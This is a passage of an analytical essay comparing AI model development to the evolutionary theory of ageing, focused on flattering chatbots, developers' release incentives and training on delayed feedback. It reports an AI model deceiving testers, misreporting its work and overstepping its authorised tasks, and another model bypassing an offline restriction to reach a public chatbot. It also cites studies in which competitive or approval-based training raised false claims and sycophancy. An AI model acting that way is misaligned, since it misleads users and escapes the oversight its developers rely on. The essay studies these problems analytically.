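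The FTC inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and such investigations can lead to civil penalties (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). They can also end without any action (Asianet Newsable, *AI Labs In Focus*). At the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

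For now, every company under investigation has to answer the FTC's questions, whether or not its models flatter users. Selection against a trait would begin only if the FTC singled out the models that had it, or if a developer changed its models because it expected the FTC to do so. The FTC had earlier asked Meta, Google and OpenAI how chatbots affect children, a question much more closely related to flattery.

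Insurance could make developers pay earlier. A court may take years to award damages, but an insurer sets its premium beforehand. If the insurer charged more for a model that did badly on a flattery test, the developer would face the cost while still choosing a version. The insurer would need a good test, because a flat premium for all chatbots would cancel out, as a flat fee would. Investors could have a similar effect. OpenAI is preparing for a public listing, and buyers may pay less for its shares if they expect large damages.

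### ChatGPT kept growing

A developer would pay most directly by losing customers, since that doesn't require a judge or a regulator. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, the month before the flattering GPT-4o update, and over 800 million that October, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number kept growing after the flattering update was exposed and after families first sued.

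The figures don't show that flattery helped. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, so nearly all of the growth came afterwards. The company also released better models and new features during those eighteen months. Isolating the effect of flattery would require knowing how many people would have used an otherwise identical but less flattering ChatGPT.

These figures also don't rule out damage from flattery. If 25 million people had left because of it in April 2025, ChatGPT could still have reached 800 million users by gaining 325 million others. Growth did slow, from roughly 43 million users a month before October 2025 to 36 million a month after it, but that could be because a product with hundreds of millions of users has fewer people left to attract. A count of weekly users also includes people who distrust ChatGPT but still use it, perhaps only for minor tasks such as finding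 recipes.

Surveys of trust could fill part of this gap if they covered particular products, since a fall in trust in AI generally would hurt honest models as well as flattering ones. Whether people acted on their distrust would also matter, because someone who trusts ChatGPT less but opens it just as often is still OpenAI's customer.

Business customers would be a better test, since many record errors, compare suppliers and renew contracts on fixed dates. Suppose a developer normally loses 5% of its business customers each quarter, but loses 8% after a widely reported failure. If its rivals' losses rise from 5% to 7% in the same quarter, two of the developer's three extra percentage points probably reflect a general loss of trust in AI, and only one is specific to the developer. Researchers would still have to ask customers why they left, because a cheaper or more capable rival could produce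 the same figures.

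## Does developers' foresight break the analogy?

A developer can predict that customers will leave and act before they do. This is a serious objection to the comparison with antagonistic pleiotropy, because natural selection can't anticipate anything. A developer knows what went wrong with earlier models and can test a new one for the same faults, then retrain, delay or cancel it. If a problem still appears after release, the developer can bring back the old version.

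Williams's formula shows how much foresight could matter. In animals, p depends on when a harm occurs, but for a developer with good foresight it depends on when somebody predicts the harm. The invented update, with its 4% early gain and 30% late loss, spread when the loss came with only one of ten decisions remaining. If the developer predicts the loss before the first decision, p is 1 and W is 1.04 × 0.7, or about 0.73. After five rounds of selection, the ratio of the disposition to its alternative would be about a fifth of its starting value.

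### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests, and that it sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

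The same model had improved in a way users would probably have liked. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it showed less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and ensuring it avoided unsafe or unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

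If persistence caused both the extra effort and the overstepping, it was the kind of trait Williams's theory describes, and foresight kept it from reaching users. Confirming that would require comparing the model with a less persistent copy. The misreporting might have a different cause.

Developers can also react quickly during training. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, bypassed the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

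However, foresight does not always stop a release. Earlier in September OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its use for hacking, after judging that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level could find new vulnerabilities and develop a way to attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI also launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Animal breeders have faced similar decisions for much longer.

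### Selective breeding and lame chickens

Selective breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection because breeders, like AI developers, have foresight. A breeder chooses the goal, decides which animals to mate, and can reject a promising animal because its relatives have a fault. An AI developer chooses the training tasks, the rewards and the version to release.

A breeder has to wait for mating and mutation to produce a useful variant, whereas training adjusts a model's weights directly towards higher reward. This gives developers finer control, but only over what the reward measures. Nobody inspects most of the answers that a training run rewards, so the only foresight during the run is what developers built into the scoring system. They make their deliberate choices when they design the rewards and when they pick a version of the model.

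Meat chickens show how a known harm can persist under selective breeding. For decades, breeding companies selected mainly for fast growth and efficient use of feed. Researchers had documented widespread leg disorders by the early 1990s. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues published *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, a British survey of 51,000 birds from 176 flocks. At an average age of 40 days, about 28% of the birds walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk, even though farms had been culling severely lame birds. The main risk factors were linked to rapid growth.

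Fast growth earns the farm money straight away, while much of the harm from lameness falls on the bird. Lameness that would start at ten weeks costs the farm nothing if it slaughters the bird at six. Breeding birds have to live longer, and those that eat freely become too heavy to reproduce well, so farms restrict their feed. The restricted diet works like Williams's suppressor genes, but it also leaves the birds hungry.

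Breeding companies did eventually select for better legs. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell et al., 2012) reported that leg defects had become less common, and that their genetic link with body weight was weak enough for breeders to improve both leg health and weight. Most of the researchers worked for a breeding company, Aviagen, and they studied its purebred lines, not the crossbred birds that farms raise for meat. Much of the selection took place before the British survey, which still found more than a quarter of birds walking poorly.

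A breeder who can see the fault still has to decide how much it matters. Suppose one cockerel's offspring weigh 100 grams more than average at slaughter and 20% of them are lame, while a second cockerel's offspring weigh 90 grams more than average and 10% are lame. If the breeder treats each percentage point of lameness as equivalent to losing half a gram, the first cockerel scores 90 and the second 85, so the breeder chooses the first. If each point counts as two grams, the same information gives scores of 60 and 70, and the breeder chooses the second.

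### When a foreseen cost does not change the decision

An AI developer faces a similar calculation. In a simple model, it releases a version if

early gain > s × d × c

Here c is the total late cost to everyone and s is the developer's share of it. The discount d, between 0 and 1, reflects how much less the developer cares about a cost because it comes later and because holding back might let a rival get ahead.

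Suppose the early gain is 1, the total harm is 10, the developer bears a fifth of that harm, and d is 0.4. The developer then counts the harm as 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8. Because 0.8 is less than 1, the developer releases the version, even though it has correctly predicted that the total harm will be ten times the gain. Better tests alone would not change its decision unless they showed that the total harm was above 12.5.

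| Situation | s | d | c | Cost as the developer counts it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.8 | release |
| Tests reveal a higher cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.96 | release |
| Courts make the developer pay more | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | hold back |
| Rivals agree to wait too | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 1.2 | hold back |

Like Williams's p, the product of s and d determines how much a late harm counts. But people can change s and d on purpose, through liability, insurance or agreements between rivals. Rai notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026. If developers kept to such a pace, each would have less to fear from waiting, and d would rise.

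Foresight can also reveal a third option, which is to repair the version before releasing it. Suppose a repair keeps 70% of the early gain and removes 90% of the late loss. Releasing the unrepaired version leaves the developer with 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while releasing the repaired one leaves it with 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62. The developer would choose the repair, even though the unrepaired version was worth releasing by the inequality alone. If the repair kept only a fifth of the gain, it would leave 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, and the developer would skip it. Repair was relatively attractive to chicken breeders because they could improve the birds' legs and keep most of the growth.

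This model may help explain why OpenAI held back one AI model and released others. OpenAI already had a new flagship on the market, GPT-6 Astra, so the early gain from releasing its successor was smaller. The company was also dealing with lawsuits and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, so it could expect to bear more of the cost of another incident. These are guesses, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what values it would give s, d and c. The GPT-4o case was different because the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off gave little idea of how large c was.

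### Competing for customers, votes and attention

If developers bear only a small share of the harm, competition could favour harmful behaviour even when everyone foresees it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news.

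For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

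The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Its election figures do too. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same run, using only runs trained with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, where 50% is a tie.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims before | After |
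|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, which won more readers after competitive training but made false claims almost three times as often. Llama also won more readers, but its false claims became less common. In sales, Qwen's false claims rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 pitches, with almost no gain in win rate. A Llama pitch or post that contained an error might have won for another reason, such as a livelier style. So the experiment shows that competitive training often brings harm with it, but not that dishonesty won over the audience.

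The harms went beyond false claims. Populist language in campaign messages rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became more common, though they stayed below 2% for both models. Throughout, the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Simulated audiences can't buy a product and find out that it isn't as described. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. A real buyer might return the case and leave a bad review, but the simulated customer does nothing after choosing. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims, which might reduce the harm.

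The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age and income, training still raised win rates, and misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The researchers checked one result with people, who were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the early gain in sales seems to be real. But these people did not buy anything either, and the study did not measure any later harm to the model or its developer. For the release inequality, the study provides evidence about the early gain and one part of c, the harm to the public, but none about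 s or d.

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers' foresight also depends on the information they get, and the trait they are trying to judge can distort that information. A customer who has just talked to a sales chatbot rates the conversation partly by how well she expects the purchase to turn out. If the chatbot has exaggerated, she expects too much and rates the conversation too highly. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

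In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by collecting the feedback later. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what would happen next, for example whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needed. The customer rates the conversation only after this simulation.

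For this to work, the simulated outcome has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, but it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. If the simulator wrongly predicts that most televisions break within a year, the ratings will contain errors, but the chatbot still can't get a better rating by making the customer optimistic about breakdowns.

In the main experiments, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the simulator. Liang and colleagues measured true utility, or how well each purchase turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scored 0.8. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, the ratings rose but true utility fell below zero. Training on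 ratings given after the outcome raised both.

They then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half of whom talked to each version. Participants had a list of products and a requirement to meet, and chose their questions from a menu. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
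|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The version trained on immediate feedback made a good first impression and then disappointed, as antagonistic pleiotropy would predict. This partly answers the objection about foresight, because the two versions' first ratings were almost the same, and a developer that looked only at those would have had no warning.

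That similarity fits the theory poorly, though. The theory predicts that flies selected for late reproduction will do worse early in life. Here, selecting on late ratings lowered early ratings by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. The honest chatbot was about as pleasant to talk to as the deceptive one. If this held for real products, a developer could avoid the later harm with almost no loss in early ratings, and the trait would persist only because nobody had collected the later ones.

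There are reasons to doubt it would hold. Participants read prepared answers about products they did not need and spent no money of their own. A shopper also has a specific need, and a chatbot can admit that a television lacks 8K resolution without insulting anyone. It is harder to tell someone pleasantly that she was wrong in a quarrel, and in Naveed and Fain's experiment people gave lower ratings to the persona that put accuracy first.

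### How late is late enough?

Shopping also has an outcome that a simulator can supply in seconds. The outcome of advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear, and many other things will influence it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training therefore relies on whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval of the next answer. They want developers to offer at least one widely available mode that users can choose and that is trained for long-term well-being. It would be judged by results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals.

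Work on Ash, a mental health chatbot, shows how hard it is to train on a delayed result. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, most of them from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, describe this work in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including gaining an insight, complaining, and returning within a certain number of days. They then generated several candidate replies at each turn and picked the one with the best predicted effects.

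In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by their predicted effect on whether users return raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points. Choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals, most of them visible much sooner, raised it more than twice as much. A single reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back days later, so the delayed signal differed little from one possible reply to another.

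More worryingly, picking replies that users were likely to agree with produced, by itself, more than 90% of the mixture's gain in predicted retention. Zhu and colleagues regard this way of choosing replies as a form of sycophancy. Users wrote shorter messages under policies aimed at winning their approval. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers think meant that they were disclosing less, not feeling better.

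So a later score is not necessarily better. Pleasing users makes them more likely to return within days, a delayed outcome, just as it makes them more likely to give a thumbs-up. This fits the three-week study in which people with a flattering chatbot kept wanting its advice. A developer that switched from instant ratings to retention might still be rewarding flattery while believing it had fixed the problem. The company reports that its own mixture of signals improved both retention and signs of therapeutic progress in a live A/B test, so the choice of signals matters as well as the delay.

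Tutoring has a more suitable delayed measure, because a student can take a test afterwards. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained AI tutors on conversations with a simulated student, a small language model. Earlier researchers had tested students on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, which rewarded tutors for giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could use only what it had written itself.

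They scored the tutor by how much of the possible improvement the student made:

learning gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who solves the new problem 20% of the time before the lesson and 60% after it has a gain of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If the score falls, the gain is the difference between the two scores.

Under this test, giving away the answer no longer helped, but a tutor trained on the learning gain alone still did so in 61% of conversations. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". This is close to mutation accumulation. To discourage the behavior, they had to add a penalty for giving away the solution.

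The new reward also had a limited horizon. The trained tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, which helped within the conversation. But it largely abandoned the practice of withdrawing support to let students work independently, because the benefits of that practice appear over many lessons and each training episode covered a single problem. Moving the test later increased the selection weight of effects that appear by then, but later effects still had a weight of zero.

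Studies of people suggest that this matters outside simulations. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a 2026 review of research on AI tutors, reports that immediate success need not bring lasting learning, and that there is far less evidence about lasting learning than about short-term performance. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's answers immediately and again later. They often changed their ratings after acting on the advice, especially for accuracy and relevance. Ratings could rise or fall, so the study doesn't show that people were usually disappointed, only that their first ratings were incomplete.

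Developers may not always have to wait the full delay to detect long-term effects. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate these effects from short A/B tests, using several groups of users. They warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later yet still reduce a product's total value, because some users leave. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot ten times a week. An update raises this to eleven, then the novelty wears off and it returns to ten, but the update also causes 50 people to leave. Average use among those who remain is unchanged, while total use has fallen from 10,000 conversations a week to 9,500.

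Simulation can also help connect a late result to an early decision. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests AI agents that run a simulated business. The researchers can restore the business to a particular morning and try four continuations with the same history and the same future chance events. Any difference in the results then comes from what the agent did. Nobody can replay a real customer's year this way, so a developer that relies on such a simulation has to trust that it includes the harms that matter.

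How much early reward is lost by selecting on later outcomes is still largely unknown. In the shopping study, the loss was close to zero. A tutor that withholds the answer presumably reduces students' immediate success on the problem, and students in a hurry may dislike this. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became colder. Developers could make a more challenging mode optional, but the people who most enjoy flattery might be the least likely to choose it. If developers then judged the two modes by how many people used them, they could end up favoring the flattering one again.

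## Does it matter that a model has no fixed lifespan?

The analogy does not require a model to have a fixed lifespan. A developer can keep a model running for years, because nothing inside it limits how long it lasts. Williams assumed only that the probability of reaching an age falls as the age rises, without assuming a fixed lifespan or any senescence at the outset. This holds for Medawar's test-tubes, which last until somebody drops them, and for language models, which developers usually retire when they have a better one.

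### Replacement as a cause of death

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-scoring model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leading model kept its place for about seven weeks.

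The time a model spends in the lead is a poor measure of its lifespan, because people keep using it after it drops to second place, and many businesses choose a cheaper model that never led. The time until its developer releases a successor is a somewhat better measure. Epoch AI gives the release dates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 as 24 November 2025 and 5 February, 16 April and 28 May 2026, so each of the first three was the newest Opus for between six and ten and a half weeks. An old version may still be available for months after its successor is released.

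Suppose a model loses half of its remaining chances every seven weeks. An effect that appears after 14 weeks then has a selection weight of 0.25, and one that appears after six months has about 0.08. The hypothetical update, with its 4% gain and 30% loss, spreads if the loss has a weight below 0.13, so the harm must stay hidden for about 21 weeks. If the model lost half its chances every year, the harm would have to stay hidden for almost three years. Quick replacement therefore seems to favour early gains. Williams drew the same conclusion about animals, and biologists still disagree about whether he was right.

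### Birds, bats and tortoises

Williams predicted that species with high adult death rates would age quickly. Birds die less often than mammals of similar size and live longer. He attributed this to flight, which helps animals avoid accidents and predators. The ostrich and the emu were the only flightless birds among 45 with reliable age records, and both were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans, even though large animals usually outlive small ones. People had recovered ringed bats after seven years, longer than small rodents were known to live. Small tortoises, protected by their shells, could live twice as long as alligators.

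These comparisons show only correlations, and the species differ in many ways besides their death rates. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018) notes that some later tests support the prediction and others contradict it. *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis* (Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown, 2019) argues that the prediction is mathematically wrong. Its argument relies on 1966 work by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who calculated how strongly selection acts at each age.

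### Why growth makes later gains count for less

In a population growing at a steady rate r, an offspring born to a parent of age x counts in proportion to

e^(−rx) × l(x)

Here l(x) is the share of individuals that survive to age x, which Williams's selection weight already includes. Williams left out the other factor, e^(−rx), which is a discount for population growth. An offspring born later joins a larger population, so it and its descendants make up a smaller share from then on. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016) point out in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* that selection would weaken with age even if nothing ever died, because births would keep adding young individuals.

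The same discount can apply to AI products. If users bring in other users fast enough to double adoption every six months, a disposition that wins 1,000 users today will have 4,000 in a year, while one that wins its first 1,000 users a year from now will have only 1,000 then. The later gain therefore counts a quarter as much. In the formula, r is about 1.39 a year, and e^(−1.39) is 0.25. De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, compare the discount with investing in a growing economy, where early investors do best.

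The discount depends on early gains leading to further gains, as can happen when users recommend the model to others or when its income pays for a successor with the same disposition. But if new users arrive only because prices are falling, the first 1,000 users will have brought in no one else after a year, and winning them early was worth little more than winning them late.

ChatGPT's growth gives a rough idea of the discount. Between March 2025 and September 2026, its weekly users grew fast enough to double about every 14 months. At that rate, adoption won a year later counts a little over half as much. At the slower pace since October 2025, it counts nearly two-thirds as much. If the number of users stopped growing, the discount would disappear.

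Mitteldorf, in *Life History Evolution in the Context of K Selection*, calculated how much ageing extra fertility could offset in growing and steady populations. He compared a population that never ages with one that is 10% more fertile but whose death rate rises exponentially with age. Judged by how fast the populations could grow, the extra fertility made up for a death rate rising at 3.56 on his scale. Judged by the size at which each would level off, it made up for a rate of only 0.94. Early fertility could therefore offset about a quarter as much ageing in a steady population. His example assumes a birth rate eleven times the death rate, and the difference would presumably be smaller in a population that grew more slowly.

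Fertility can also change with age. An old carp may produce ten times as many eggs as one that has just matured, and Williams expected species like this to age slowly, because they produce so many of their offspring late in life. A model that businesses build into their own software may likewise gain users for months after its launch. Its later performance would then matter more than its survival alone suggests.

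### Extra deaths can cancel out

If a new danger kills animals of every age at the same rate, fewer of them reach old age, so l(x) falls. But the population also grows more slowly, which weakens the discount for growth. Wensink and colleagues show that these two changes cancel exactly. An extra death rate g multiplies l(x) by e^(−gx) and lowers r by g, which multiplies the discount factor by e^(gx), so the product of l(x) and the discount factor stays the same.

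In a population with a death rate of 20% a year and a growth rate of 10% a year, both continuous, survival to age five is 0.37 and the discount is 0.61, which gives a weight of 0.22. If the death rate rises to 25%, growth falls to 5%. Survival to age five then drops to 0.29 and the discount rises to 0.78, so the weight is still 0.22.

De Vries and colleagues make the same point with imaginary bats and mice that differ only in survival. Sixty percent of bats survive to breed, and 60% of those survive to breed again if their bodies last that long. For mice, both figures are 20%. Each breeding produces five young. A bat that can breed twice has 4.8 offspring on average, 60% more than the 3 of a bat that ages fast and can breed only once. For mice, the averages are 1.2 and 1, a difference of 20%. Slow ageing therefore looks much more valuable for bats.

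But the bat population also grows three times as fast, so a late offspring is worth less to a bat. Bats that breed twice multiply 3.51-fold per season, and those that breed once multiply threefold. For mice the figures are 1.17 and 1. When measured by growth rate instead of number of offspring, the advantage of slow ageing is 17% in both species.

The cancellation works only if the extra deaths affect every age equally. The table uses the same equations but halves the bats' survival at different life stages.

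| When the extra deaths occur | Survive to first breeding | Survive from first to second breeding | Advantage of breeding twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra deaths | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| At both stages | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| Only after first breeding | 60% | 30% | 9% |
| Only before first breeding | 30% | 60% | 31% |

Deaths after the first breeding roughly halve the advantage of slow ageing, while deaths before it nearly double that advantage. Moorad and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to reinterpret Williams's examples. Flight would favour a long life if it protected adults more than young animals, whatever it did to the overall death rate. They apply the same reasoning to a fruit fly experiment in which lines with high and low death rates differed in lifespan by 7% after 50 generations. The experimenters had killed adult flies but not larvae, so the extra deaths depended on age.

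AI replacement is usually closest to the third row, because a new version displaces an older one. The calculation with a seven-week half-life assumed that replacement was equally likely at every age. If it were, the risk of replacement would cancel out in a growing market. Quick replacement favours early gains because it mostly affects older models. Failures at launch have the opposite effect, because if most new products find no customers in their first week, the later performance of the few that do counts for more.

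### A market that has stopped growing

Crowding eventually stops populations from growing. Day and Abrams (2020), in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, show that Williams' hypothesis can then hold even for deaths that strike all ages equally. If the population stays at a constant size, its growth rate r is zero and the discount for growth is always 1, so the discount can't weaken to make up for lower survival.

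The outcome then depends on how crowding limits the population. If it reduces births, extra deaths allow more births, but each individual is still less likely to reach old age. Selection therefore favours faster ageing, as Williams predicted. If crowding instead kills animals of all ages, extra deaths from another source relieve the crowding and prevent as many deaths as they cause. Survival to each age doesn't change, so selection doesn't either.

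Moorad and colleagues had accepted that crowding could matter, but only if it affected some ages more than others. Day and Abrams answered with a model of two age groups in which neither deaths nor crowding depended on age. The original three replied in *George C. Williams' problematic model of selection and senescence: Time to move on* (Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow, 2020). Day and Abrams seem to be right on the narrow point that crowding can matter even if it affects all ages equally, though they admit that a population as uniform as the one in their model probably doesn't exist.

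De Vries and colleagues then simulated ten kinds of crowding. High death rates favoured fast ageing when crowding made it harder for animals to produce young or for the young to find a place. When crowding mainly killed older animals, high death rates favoured slow ageing, the reverse of what Williams predicted.

Both kinds of crowding can affect AI products. If customers already have an assistant they like, a new product struggles to find users, much as crowding can keep young animals from finding a place. Faster replacement would then favour early gains. But if developers are short of computing power, they may shut down their oldest models to free some up, which is more like crowding that kills older animals. Withdrawing more models for unrelated reasons could then relieve the shortage and let others run longer, so good performance late in life would matter more. It is an open question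 which kind of crowding is stronger in the AI market, and the answer could differ between a free chatbot and a model that businesses pay to use.

### Models reproduce more like plants than like animals

Williams expected senescence wherever organisms had evolved a soma, a body separate from what they pass on, and nowhere else. Some lines of single-celled animals die out after a time, but others of the same species can keep dividing as long as conditions stay favourable.

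Plants were a harder case, because many of a tree's cells can give rise to shoots that become new trees. Williams suggested treating the whole clone as the individual and each tree as an expendable part of it. On this view, the trees should age without the clone aging. Growers have propagated some varieties from cuttings for centuries, and they are still vigorous even though each plant lives for only years or decades.

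A line of AI models resembles such a clone. A developer can start a new version from the old version's weights, much as a grower takes a cutting. The developer can also train a new model on users' ratings of an old model's answers, or on text the old model wrote, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they used GPT-4o's rewritten replies to make other models warmer. What a model writes after release can therefore shape its successors, whereas an animal's experiences do not normally alter the genes it passes on.

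A model withdrawn from public use may still reproduce in this way. Williams counted parents who were still caring for dependent children as part of the breeding population, even if they could no longer have children. Similarly, a withdrawn model may go on writing training examples or grading the answers of newer models, so its dispositions could still spread.

Faults can spread along with useful traits. Some plant varieties that seemed to be ageing actually had viruses, which passed through cuttings but not through seeds. The same clones thrived in regions without the viruses. ChatGPT's goblin habit, which spread partly through a feedback loop in training, was rather like such a virus. Training a new model without text from its predecessors would be like growing a plant from seed. It might remove such a fault, but not if the scoring system still rewarded the fault.

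The lack of a separate soma also affects when a harm appears. An animal's offspring begins with a young body, so a harm that appears late in life is again far off. But a new version of a chatbot takes over its predecessor's users and their notes. If flattery becomes harmful only when an assistant has a year's worth of notes about its user, the new version's flattery is harmful from its first day. A developer that tests the new version with long-standing users can then find the harm before release, when its selection weight is still high.

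Harms that depend on users' habits can also outlast a model version. People who have stopped checking an assistant's answers will probably not start again when a new version is released. Reproduction in animals resets the conditions that make a gene harmful, but replacing a model resets very little outside the model. This makes antagonistic pleiotropy harder to sustain over many model versions than over many generations of animals.

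Individual versions can still be short-lived by design. Williams discussed red blood cells, which the body constantly replaces. He thought a cell able to last forever might carry oxygen less well, and that lasting forever might be only slightly more useful than lasting a very long time. Selection could then favour cells that work better but wear out. Similarly, a developer that expects to replace a version within three months has little reason to make it useful for five years, and may reasonably spend the money on making it better now. The version will fall behind, but customers lose little if a good replacement is ready.

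### The return of GPT-4o

An animal's death is permanent, but a developer can store a model's weights and put the model back into service. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they missed the older model's warmth. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers, and the model stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

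GPT-4o's appeal may therefore have kept it in service longer. That would be a problem for the claim that flattery is rewarded early and costly later, because the trait would have helped the model late as well as early. The extra six months may still have mattered a great deal to the users GPT-4o allegedly harmed.

However, warmth differs from flattery, and OpenAI restored a different version of GPT-4o from the April update it had withdrawn for flattering users. Some subscribers may have wanted GPT-4o back because they had built their work around it, or because GPT-5 disappointed them in other ways. People also often resist losing a product they know well. A fair test would be whether fewer users objected when a developer removed an equally familiar model that flattered less.

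A longer life counts in evolution only if it leads to more reproduction. Keeping the old model available may therefore have mattered less than OpenAI's decision that same month to make GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback. OpenAI said its tests found no increase in flattery. If so, users' attachment to the old model helped pass its warmth on to GPT-5, and OpenAI did not have to bring back the flattery to satisfy them.
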